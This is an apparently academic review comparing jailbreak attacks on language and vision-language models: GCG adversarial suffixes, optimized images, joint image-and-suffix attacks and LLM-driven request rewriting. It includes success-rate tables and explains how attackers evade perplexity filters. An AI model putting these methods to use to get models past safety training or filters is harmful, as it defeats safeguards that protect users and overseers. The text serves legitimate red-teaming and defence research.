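Testing candidate suffixes accounts for nearly all of GCG's computation. Each GCG step runs the model on 512 suffixes and changes one token, while each PGD step on an image computes one gradient and changes nearly every pixel. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report that GCG uses 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 500 steps of 513 evaluations on each of two models. They describe GCG as needing five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. That is about right for image classifiers,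 where one to five gradient computations can be enough. Jailbreak images often take hundreds or thousands of steps, so the gap between them and GCG is far smaller.

### What GCG achieved

GCG is a small change to AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. GCG tests swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of candidates per step:

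| | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| One suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Universal suffix, 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

GBDA, one of the two methods that had failed against Vicuna in tests by Carlini and colleagues, also failed here. It produced no exact strings and succeeded on at most 6% of the requests. Vicuna had looked robust in the earlier tests because the attacks were weak.

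Zou and colleagues optimized the universal suffix on the summed losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all 25 from the start. On LLaMA-2, the universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 56% for suffixes made for single requests. Niu and colleagues saw the same pattern with universal images, so training on several requests helps with both text and images.

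Zou and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the model made any reasonable attempt to comply. Most GCG attacks failed under Zhu and colleagues' stricter criteria, so a comparison between text and image attacks needs the same judge for both.

### The size of the search space

Qi and colleagues compared the number of possible images with the number of possible texts. An input image for MiniGPT-4 has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^150,528, or about 10^362,507, possible images. MiniGPT-4 represents the image as 32 visual tokens, and a text of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allows 10^128 possible strings.

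Which attack is easier depends on whether successful inputs exist and whether the search can find them, not on these counts. Even 10^128 strings are far too many to try, and the attacker needs only one that works.

Bailey and colleagues' results on LLaVA show that a larger search space does not always produce a more effective attack. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, each colour value has at most three options, giving up to 3^150,528, or about 10^71,820, possible images. The optimized image they found jailbroke the model on 10% of requests, close to the 4% for an ordinary picture. A 32-token GCG suffix, from a space of roughly 10^144 strings, did so on 82%.

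The large number of possible images includes a vast number that the model would treat almost identically. A more useful advantage of images is that a small change in a pixel causes a small change in the loss, so each gradient is a fairly reliable guide to the next step.

### Equal numbers of tokens on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues also replaced the image in MiniGPT-4's input with 32 text tokens and optimized these on the same 66 derogatory sentences for the same 5,000 iterations. The text search, which used AutoPrompt's algorithm, took about 12 times as much computation as the image search. The last row of the table gives the share of toxicity prompts that produced an answer Perspective API flagged.

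| | Ordinary image | Optimized text | Image, 16/255 | Image, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2% | 58.5% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 24.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Toxicity prompts | 34.8% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 66.0% |

The optimized text produced harmful content about 46% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary image and 82% for the unconstrained adversarial image. These averages are weighted by the number of instructions in each category. On violence and crime, the text halved the model's compliance rate. The model may have produced rants instead of answers, a known weakness of the corpus objective, but this explanation is not in the paper.

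On the toxicity prompts, however, the text made the model about as abusive as the 16/255 image did, even though the text's loss on the corpus stayed higher throughout.

This experiment matched the number of tokens and gave text the larger computing budget, so the comparison is fair to the text method it used. But Zou and colleagues later showed that GCG was much better than AutoPrompt, especially at producing exact strings. Qi and colleagues warn that better text optimization could narrow the gap, and that no theorem proves attacks through images must be easier. A control with 32 ordinary words in place of the image would also have helped, since the baseline comes from a picture.

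### Jailbreaks and exact control on LLaVA

Bailey and colleagues used GCG to optimize 32 tokens on LLaVA, leaving the image empty, for three of the behaviours they had tested with images.

| | Exact string | Leaking the user's text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |
| Image, 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Neither images nor text suffixes were clearly better for jailbreaks. The image at 8/255 did ten points better than the suffix, a difference of about two standard errors with 100 test requests, but the suffix did 18 points better than the image with no perturbation limit. The paper's claim that text does worse than images on all three behaviours at budgets of 8/255 and above is true only if "above" excludes the image with no limit.

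The images have a very large lead on the other two behaviours, although the strict scoring exaggerates it for the exact-string attack. Most answers to that attack's text suffix contained the attacker's sentence followed by some wrong tokens, and they were on average about 12 single-character edits from the target. A user would often still have seen the malicious web address. The suffix for the leaking attack did fail. Its answers averaged 94 edits from the target, and the model often wrote fragments of the email command but failed to put the user's text in the right place.

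A jailbreak only has to make the model more likely to give an answer it can already write, while the leaking attack has to make it copy text in a specified format. GCG seems to work much better for jailbreaking than for leaking. This is probably a limit of GCG's search rather than of text itself, since someone can also ask a model in plain writing to repeat a sentence or fill in a template. Bailey and colleagues don't report how well such an instruction would have worked.

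The researchers say they chose 32 tokens because LLaVA converts an image into that many, but 32 is MiniGPT-4's number. LLaVA divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which produces 256 visual tokens, so the image attack probably had eight times as many positions to work with as the text attack.

### Chameleon with and without the shortcut

Rando and colleagues compared GCG with optimized images on Chameleon, the early-fusion model, using the same 80 requests and the same kind of target. They ran GCG for 200 steps and the image attack for 500.

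| | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% |
| GCG, one text per request | 63.8% |
| Images, one-hot shortcut on | 71.3% |
| The same images, normal tokenization | 47.5% |

The paper concludes that images outperform text, but with the shortcut on, the difference is six requests out of 80, about one standard error. On Chameleon as released, the images succeeded on 38 requests and GCG on 51. GCG's text needs no shortcut, so text did better in the setting an outside attacker would face.

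The same problem affects the comparison of universal attacks. With ten training requests, GCG succeeded on 50.0% of new requests and the best universal image on 72.5%. But that image relied on the embedding shortcut, and the single-request images made with that shortcut all failed when it was removed. The universal image made with the one-hot shortcut succeeded on 53.8% with the shortcut on, only slightly more than GCG.

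Text suffixes did slightly better than images against Circuit Breakers. GCG suffixes succeeded on 10.0% of requests, compared with 0.0% and 3.8% for images made with the two shortcuts. The counts behind these rates are small, at most eight requests each.

### Checking the cost estimate

Rando and colleagues estimate that optimizing an image takes about a third of the computation that GCG does. They count each pass of one token through the model, and weight a backward pass three times as heavily as a forward one. A successful attack of either kind took about 100 steps. An image adds 1,024 tokens, and each step runs them forwards and backwards once. GCG adds 20 tokens, and each step runs them forwards 512 times and backwards once.

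The paper gives GCG about 20,000 backward operations. Twenty tokens over 100 steps makes 2,000.

| | Image | GCG, as published | GCG, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward operations | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Backward operations | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Total cost | 400,000 | 1,060,000 | 1,006,000 |
| Cost relative to the image | 1 | 2.65 | 2.5 |

The slip barely matters, because forward operations account for most of GCG's computation. Leaving out the rest of the prompt matters more, because the model also has to process the request, the chat markers and the target text, and GCG repeats much of that work for each of its 512 candidates. If this extra text adds 40 tokens and the software recomputes everything, GCG takes about seven times as much computation as optimizing the image. An efficient program can reuse the computation for any text before the suffix, which would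 lower the ratio.

The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to train the shortcut. An attacker has to train it only once, and attacks on LLaVA-style models don't require this training.

### Turning a jailbreak image into text

Niu and colleagues used an image to attack LLaMA-2, a text-only model. They optimized a jailbreak image on MiniGPT-4, which can use LLaMA-2 as its language model. They then recorded the vectors that LLaMA-2 received from the image and, for each vector, looked up the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Choosing one token per position gives a string, which the attacker adds to a request and sends to LLaMA-2 without any image.

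Optimizing the image first is meant to make the search for a text suffix easier. GCG has to consider the whole vocabulary at every position, while this method considers only a few tokens near a vector known to work.

| | Success on new requests |
|---|---|
| GCG | 84.0% |
| Nearest token at every position | 30.0% |
| One random choice among the near tokens | 33.8% |
| Any of 5 random choices | 86.0% |
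| Any of 20 random choices | 93.0% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that their method beats GCG with almost no computation. The comparison is uneven because GCG gets one suffix, while their method gets five or 20 strings. If each string works 33.8% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of five will work 87% of the time (1 − 0.662⁵), close to the reported 86%. When each method gets only one string, GCG's success rate is about 50 percentage points higher.

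The GCG and AutoPrompt figures in the paper are also identical to those that Zou and colleagues published, so Niu and colleagues probably didn't rerun them. They may also have counted responses that merely repeated the request as successes, as they did for images. The claim of almost no cost doesn't account for optimizing the image.

A success rate of 30% is still surprising, because replacing each vector with its nearest token is crude and the modality gap suggests that doing so would destroy the effect. GBDA and another text optimizer, PEZ, score 0% on LLaMA-2 in the same comparison, so an arbitrary string of odd tokens probably achieves little. Some of what makes an image a jailbreak apparently survives conversion to text, at least on this model.

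### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so software can detect them by measuring how improbable the text is. For a prompt of n tokens, the log perplexity is

log PPL = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A filter rejects any prompt whose average negative log-probability per token (using natural logs) is above a threshold. Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each and a suffix has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The request alone scores 2.3, the suffix 9.2 and the whole prompt 5.8. Long ordinary text can therefore offset a suffix's high score, so some filters score short windows of text separately.

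Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so that it would pass every request without a suffix. On five models, at most 1% of prompts with a GCG suffix passed this filter, and none passed a version that checked windows of ten tokens. On average, the whole-prompt filter also rejected 6% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 9%. These rates are too high for a chat service to refuse every flagged prompt, but it could send flagged prompts for further checks.

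An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss:

L(s) = (1 − α) · L_target(s) + α · L_PPL(s)

With α = 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher values of α, the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped. The attack then succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter. If these outcomes were independent, about 17% of attempts would both succeed and pass the filter. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues contrast this with images, where they expect an optimizer to satisfy both goals easily.

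An adversarial image avoids a text perplexity filter because the request beside it can be in plain words. A LLaVA-style backbone doesn't predict visual tokens, so perplexity can't be computed for them. Chameleon does predict image tokens, which let Rando and colleagues compare the perplexity of the two attacks. GCG's text raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51 compared with a clean prompt. Jailbreak images lowered it by 1.14 to 1.21 compared with ordinary pictures, so their tokens were more predictable to Chameleon. But one universal GCG suffix raised perplexity by only 0.14, so not every suffix would stand out in a whole-prompt average.

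These filters help only if someone other than the attacker runs the model. An attacker with their own copy can switch the filters off or, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

### Comparisons on newer models

In reported results, optimized text suffixes transfer between models better than optimized images do. Rando and colleagues' best GCG suffix raised the success rate on a LLaVA-1.6 model by 32.5 points, while their images raised it by 1.2. Cui and colleagues, however, consider transfer limited for text suffixes too.

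*FORCE* (2025) introduces a method for making images that transfer better and compares it with ordinary PGD images and with GCG. The GCG suffixes came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, so for most of the models below the text attack is also a transfer attack.

| | GCG | PGD image | FORCE image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 with a Mistral backbone | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 84% | 92% |
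| Idefics3 | 34% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 5% | 11% |

GCG did best on two of the five models. One of them has a Mistral backbone, so the suffix was optimized on a model closely related to the one it attacked. *FORCE* suggests that differences in training data and safety training explain the mixed results, but the choice of source model could also explain some of them. The table gives no rates without an attack, and InstructBLIP often complies with harmful prompts when it is given an ordinary picture, so part of its 53% may not be due to the suffix.

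GCG is still the usual text method in this work. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), for instance, optimized GCG suffixes on pairs of models from the Prismatic suite, with 25 requests and no image. Zhu and colleagues found that GCG can be much stronger than its standard version when it is given better-chosen prefixes as targets. None of the comparisons with images gave the text attack such targets, so they may understate what optimized text can do. Better targets might also help image attacks, so a fair test would use the same targets for both.

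## Optimizing the image and the text together

An attacker with the model's weights can use an adversarial image and an adversarial suffix together. Combining them could help because an image is easier to optimize against refusals, while text is better at stating what the answer should contain.

Safety training may also miss the combination, since few training requests include both an optimized image and a string of odd tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *Align is not Enough* that an attacker who also has an image can use a shorter suffix, which a perplexity filter is less likely to catch.

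### One loss, two kinds of step

With an image x, a suffix s, and N training requests qᵢ with target texts aᵢ, the joint loss is

L(x, s) = −[log p(a₁ | x, q₁, s) + … + log p(a_N | x, q_N, s)]

Each input has its own limit, as in the general formula in Jain and colleagues' survey. The image's limit is usually ε, and the suffix's limit is a number of tokens.

One backward pass gives the derivatives for both the pixels and the suffix's embeddings. The attack can update the image immediately, but GCG has to test candidate token swaps before it changes the suffix. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), a defence paper, says joint optimization takes a lot of compute because of this testing and because every new image has to pass through a large vision encoder. Its method instead trains the model against perturbations placed before and after the request,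 which stand in for the image and the suffix. *E²AT* (2025), also a defence, keeps PGD for the image and a token search for the suffix, and trains the model to resist both. *JailBound* (2025), an attack, also minimizes a single total loss over the pixel changes and the suffix tokens.

Several attacks alternate, changing one input while holding the other fixed. This can get stuck, as in this invented example of the loss for four pairs:

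| | Old suffix | New suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Old image | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| New image | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Changing only the image or only the suffix raises the loss, so an attacker who changes one at a time and accepts only improvements stays at a loss of 2.0 and never finds the image-suffix pair with a loss of 0.5.

The best pair of image and suffix can never have a higher loss than the best image with the starting suffix, because that combination is one of the candidate pairs. A lower joint loss is therefore not evidence that the two inputs work especially well together.

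### The Universal Master Key

Wang and colleagues published an early joint attack in 2024 and called the finished image and suffix a Universal Master Key. To avoid both off-topic rants and empty agreement, they optimized first for harmful sentences and then for agreement:

1. Stage one starts from random noise and optimizes the image for 5,000 steps on Qi and colleagues' 66 derogatory sentences, without any text input.
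2. Stage two adds a suffix of 20 tokens and runs for 2,000 steps on 66 AdvBench requests, with targets that agree and restate the request. It makes one GCG swap, chosen from 250 candidates, for every ten PGD steps on the image.

They attacked one model, MiniGPT-4 with a Vicuna-13B backbone, and judged the answers by hand, accepting only those that were harmful, relevant and useful. The table gives the results on 100 new AdvBench requests.

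| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| GCG suffix | 50% |
| Image optimized on the derogatory sentences | 64% |
| Image optimized for agreement | 83% |
| Image optimized in both stages, no suffix | 89% |
| Image and suffix, stage two only | 92% |
| Image and suffix, both stages | 96% |

The full attack beat the derogatory-corpus image by 32 points, but more than half of that gap comes from changing the optimization target, since an image optimized for agreement reached 83% without a suffix. Adding the suffix gained nine points without stage one and seven with it. Adding stage one gained six points without the suffix and four with it. With 100 requests, each of these four gains is smaller than two standard errors, although all are positive.

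The text-only baseline looks weak. GCG gained only 13 points over no attack, whereas Zou and colleagues' suffixes jailbroke Vicuna-7B almost every time. Stricter judging could explain part of the difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks on Qi and colleagues' 40 harmful instructions. The average success rate, weighted by the number of instructions in each category, was 46% without an attack, 68% with the agreement image, 81% with the corpus image and 91% with the full attack. The corpus image did better than the agreement image here, the reverse of their order on AdvBench, probably because the agreement image had been optimized on AdvBench requests. The full attack had the highest success rate on both sets, which is a better argument for combining the two targets than the small gains on AdvBench.

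Stage two seems to undo some of the effect of stage one. With only the image from the finished key, Perspective API flagged 77% of MiniGPT-4's continuations of the toxicity prompts, compared with 67% for the corpus image. But the share of identity attacks, the main subject of the corpus, was only 7% with the key's image, compared with 18% with the corpus image.

Wang and colleagues show that the loss drops after each suffix swap, even late in the optimization, and they take this as further evidence that the text matters. However, the drop is nearly guaranteed, because GCG picks the candidate with the lowest loss on the same batch of requests. They also report that the key transfers poorly to other models.

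### Using each input to guide the other

Wang, Hu and colleagues alternate in longer blocks. They optimize the image for 50 steps with the suffix fixed, then the suffix for 20 steps with the image fixed, and repeat this for 50 rounds. To avoid overfitting, they also compute the gradient at five random points near the current image and use these gradients to correct the image's next step.

They trained on 25 AdvBench requests, with a suffix of only ten tokens and no limit on the pixel changes. The table gives the share of new requests that the model fulfilled, according to GPT-4.

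| | LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna backbone) | MiniGPT-v2 (Llama 2 backbone) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 20 tokens | 75% | 77% |
| Image optimized on a harmful corpus | 46% | 66% |
| Image and suffix, 10 tokens | 80% | 85% |

The joint attack worked at least as well on the model with the Llama 2 backbone, the more thoroughly safety-trained of the two. It beat GCG by a modest five and eight points, but GCG scored higher on LLaVA under a keyword judge, 92% to 88%. The table doesn't include a success rate for an ordinary image.

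The joint attack's advantage was often larger when Wang, Hu and colleagues tried it on other models. The image-text pair optimized on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded on 46% of requests with the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 10% for GCG and 24% for the image alone. The pair optimized on MiniGPT-v2 succeeded on 74% with CogVLM, compared with 42% for GCG and 30% for the image alone. On GPT-4o, however, the joint attack succeeded on only 2% to 4% of requests, about the same as GCG, even with one to three worked examples before the request.

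### Letting a language model rewrite the request

Some attackers avoid the token search by having a second language model reword the request. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, BAP. It first optimizes an image, without a request, to elicit sentences that agree to help or discourage refusals. This takes 3,000 steps at a budget of 32/255. The image is then sent with the harmful request. If the attack fails, ChatGPT analyses the answer and rewrites the request, for up to five rounds. The image is not optimized again for the rewritten requests.

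BAP succeeded 68.17% of the time on MiniGPT-4, averaged over 13 kinds of harmful request. The rate was 37.41% without an attack and 44.01% with images that Ying and colleagues optimized separately for each kind of request using Qi and colleagues' method. The effect was much larger on requests that the model normally refuses, such as those about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 2.13% to 59.04%. For legal, financial and health advice, the model complied more than 80% of the time even without an attack.

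BAP makes several attempts at each request and stops at the first success. A fairer control would sample the model repeatedly with the image and the original request. Ying and colleagues do report that removing either the image or the rewriting lowers the success rate, and that the first rewrite brings the largest gain.

In MJPA, the image-and-text version of JPA, Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated attempts by choosing the text without needing to see any answers. They start with a finished JPA image, and a language model rewrites the request three times, for example by surrounding it with distracting tasks. JPA's predictor scores each version from the model's activations, and the method is meant to discard a rewrite that lowers the score. The printed algorithm doesn't quite do this, because it never compares the first rewrite with the original request and returns the last rewrite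 even if it was rejected.

The table gives the share of unsafe answers. Xu and colleagues made all the images on MiniGPT-4, so the other rows measure transfer.

| | Ordinary image | JPA, image only | BAP | MJPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 51.54% | 79.92% | 71.14% | 87.42% |
| InstructBLIP | 19.70% | 39.58% | 50.72% | 52.06% |
| InternLM-VL | 16.71% | 33.72% | 38.96% | 66.50% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 31.04% | 36.91% | 32.88% | 52.57% |
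| Qwen-VL | 3.91% | 6.49% | 10.83% | 14.95% |

On MiniGPT-4, rewriting added 7.5 points to JPA's 28, and JPA's image alone beat BAP's image and text together, so a better image can evidently matter more than a second input. On three of the four other models, rewriting added more than the image had. But Xu and colleagues did not test the rewritten requests with an ordinary picture, so the rewritten text might have done nearly as well without the adversarial image. They also did not run this test on GPT-4o, where MJPA raised the rate from 26.08% to 69.96% on a different set of requests.

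In *JPS*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) alternate between optimizing the image and the text. They optimize an image at 32/255, then a group of language-model agents writes one text for all requests, meant to make the answers more specific and useful. They then optimize the image further with the new text, and run this cycle for five rounds. Almost all the gain came in the first round, when success rates on the three models rose from 80.5–84% to 92–96%. The next four rounds changed each rate by at most 2.5 points overall.

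Chen and colleagues also tested the earlier joint attacks with a stricter measure of whether an answer fulfils the request. On requests from MM-SafetyBench, the Universal Master Key raised the ordinary success rate on InternVL2 from 37% to 79%, but it raised the share of fulfilled requests only from 36% to 39%. Nearly all the apparent gain was therefore empty agreement or other unhelpful text. The attack did better on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, where it raised the share of fulfilled requests from 6.5% to 37.5%.

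### Synergy or a larger search

Attacks that optimize both the image and the text have more to adjust and usually use more computation, so they could do better than attacks on one input even if the image and text don't reinforce each other. To tell whether they do, researchers need to compare these attacks with image-only and text-only attacks that have the same target and use the same amount of computation. They also need to pair an image and a text that they optimized separately, to test whether adapting each to the other helps.

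| | Image only | Text only | Separately optimized pair | Equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Master Key | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Align is not Enough* | yes | yes | yes | no |
| BAP | yes | yes | no | no |
| MJPA | yes | no | no | no |
| *JPS* | yes | yes | no | no |

Wang, Hu and colleagues ran the only test of a separately optimized pair, combining a GCG suffix with a corpus image. Their joint attack did better than this pair on all five models they tried. But the corpus image had been optimized for a different target, so the weakness of that image could explain the result.

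The single-input tests allow a rough calculation. Let f_none be the share of requests that fail without an attack, and f_image and f_text the shares that fail with each input alone. If the two inputs act independently, the share that fails with both should be

f_both = f_image · f_text / f_none

The table compares this prediction with the observed success rate. For *JPS*, it uses the share of HarmBench requests that were fulfilled. Wang, Hu and colleagues don't report a success rate for requests made without an attack, so the table assumes it is zero in their rows. This assumption gives the highest possible prediction.

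| Test | Text only | Image only | Predicted together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Master Key, stage two only | 50% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| *Align is not Enough*, LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| The same pair, transferred to MiniGPT-v2 | 25% | 15% | 36% | 55% |
| The same pair, transferred to MiniGPT-4 | 32% | 27% | 50% | 64% |
| *JPS*, InternVL2 | 14.5% | 74.0% | 76% | 86.5% |
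| *JPS*, Qwen2-VL | 36.5% | 74.5% | 82% | 76.5% |
| *JPS*, MiniGPT-4 | 83.5% | 75.5% | 95% | 83.0% |

Five of the seven combinations did better than predicted, which is some evidence of synergy. The gain was clearest for the two transferred pairs, where each input was weak alone. On MiniGPT-4, however, the *JPS* text did as well with no image as with one. A defensive prompt also cut the attack's ordinary success rate on this model from 98% to 19.5%, but it had no effect on the other two models, where the text alone was much weaker.

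An image-text pair can do better than predicted even if images and text have no special effect on each other. If a model refuses whenever some internal signal is above a threshold, two changes that are each too small to bring the signal below it can do so together, and both changes could come from text. The transferred pairs fit this explanation. Adding the image to a ten-token suffix raised success to 55% on MiniGPT-v2 and 64% on MiniGPT-4, but GCG's 20-token suffix reached 50% and 59% without an adversarial image.

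In the opposite control, Wang and colleagues replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image. This gave the attacker 64 visual tokens to influence, compared with 32 visual tokens and 20 text tokens in the original attack. On the 40 instructions, the two images succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the image and suffix. When the attack failed, the model had often repeated its agreement or stopped after it. The result suggests that having more tokens to influence is not enough to match the original attack. But MiniGPT-4's developers trained it mostly on single images with text, so a second image could have disrupted its output for reasons unrelated to the attack.

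The two-image attack also used less computation, because it tested no token swaps. Rando and colleagues count a backward pass as three forward passes, so the 7,000 image steps of the full attack took about as much computation as 28,000 forward passes. Testing 250 candidates for each of 200 swaps added another 50,000. The full attack therefore used nearly three times as much computation as an image-only version with the same number of image steps. With the same total computation, an attacker could have optimized the image for about 12,500 more steps, or made several images and kept the best. Either might have closed the seven-point gap that the suffix made on AdvBench.
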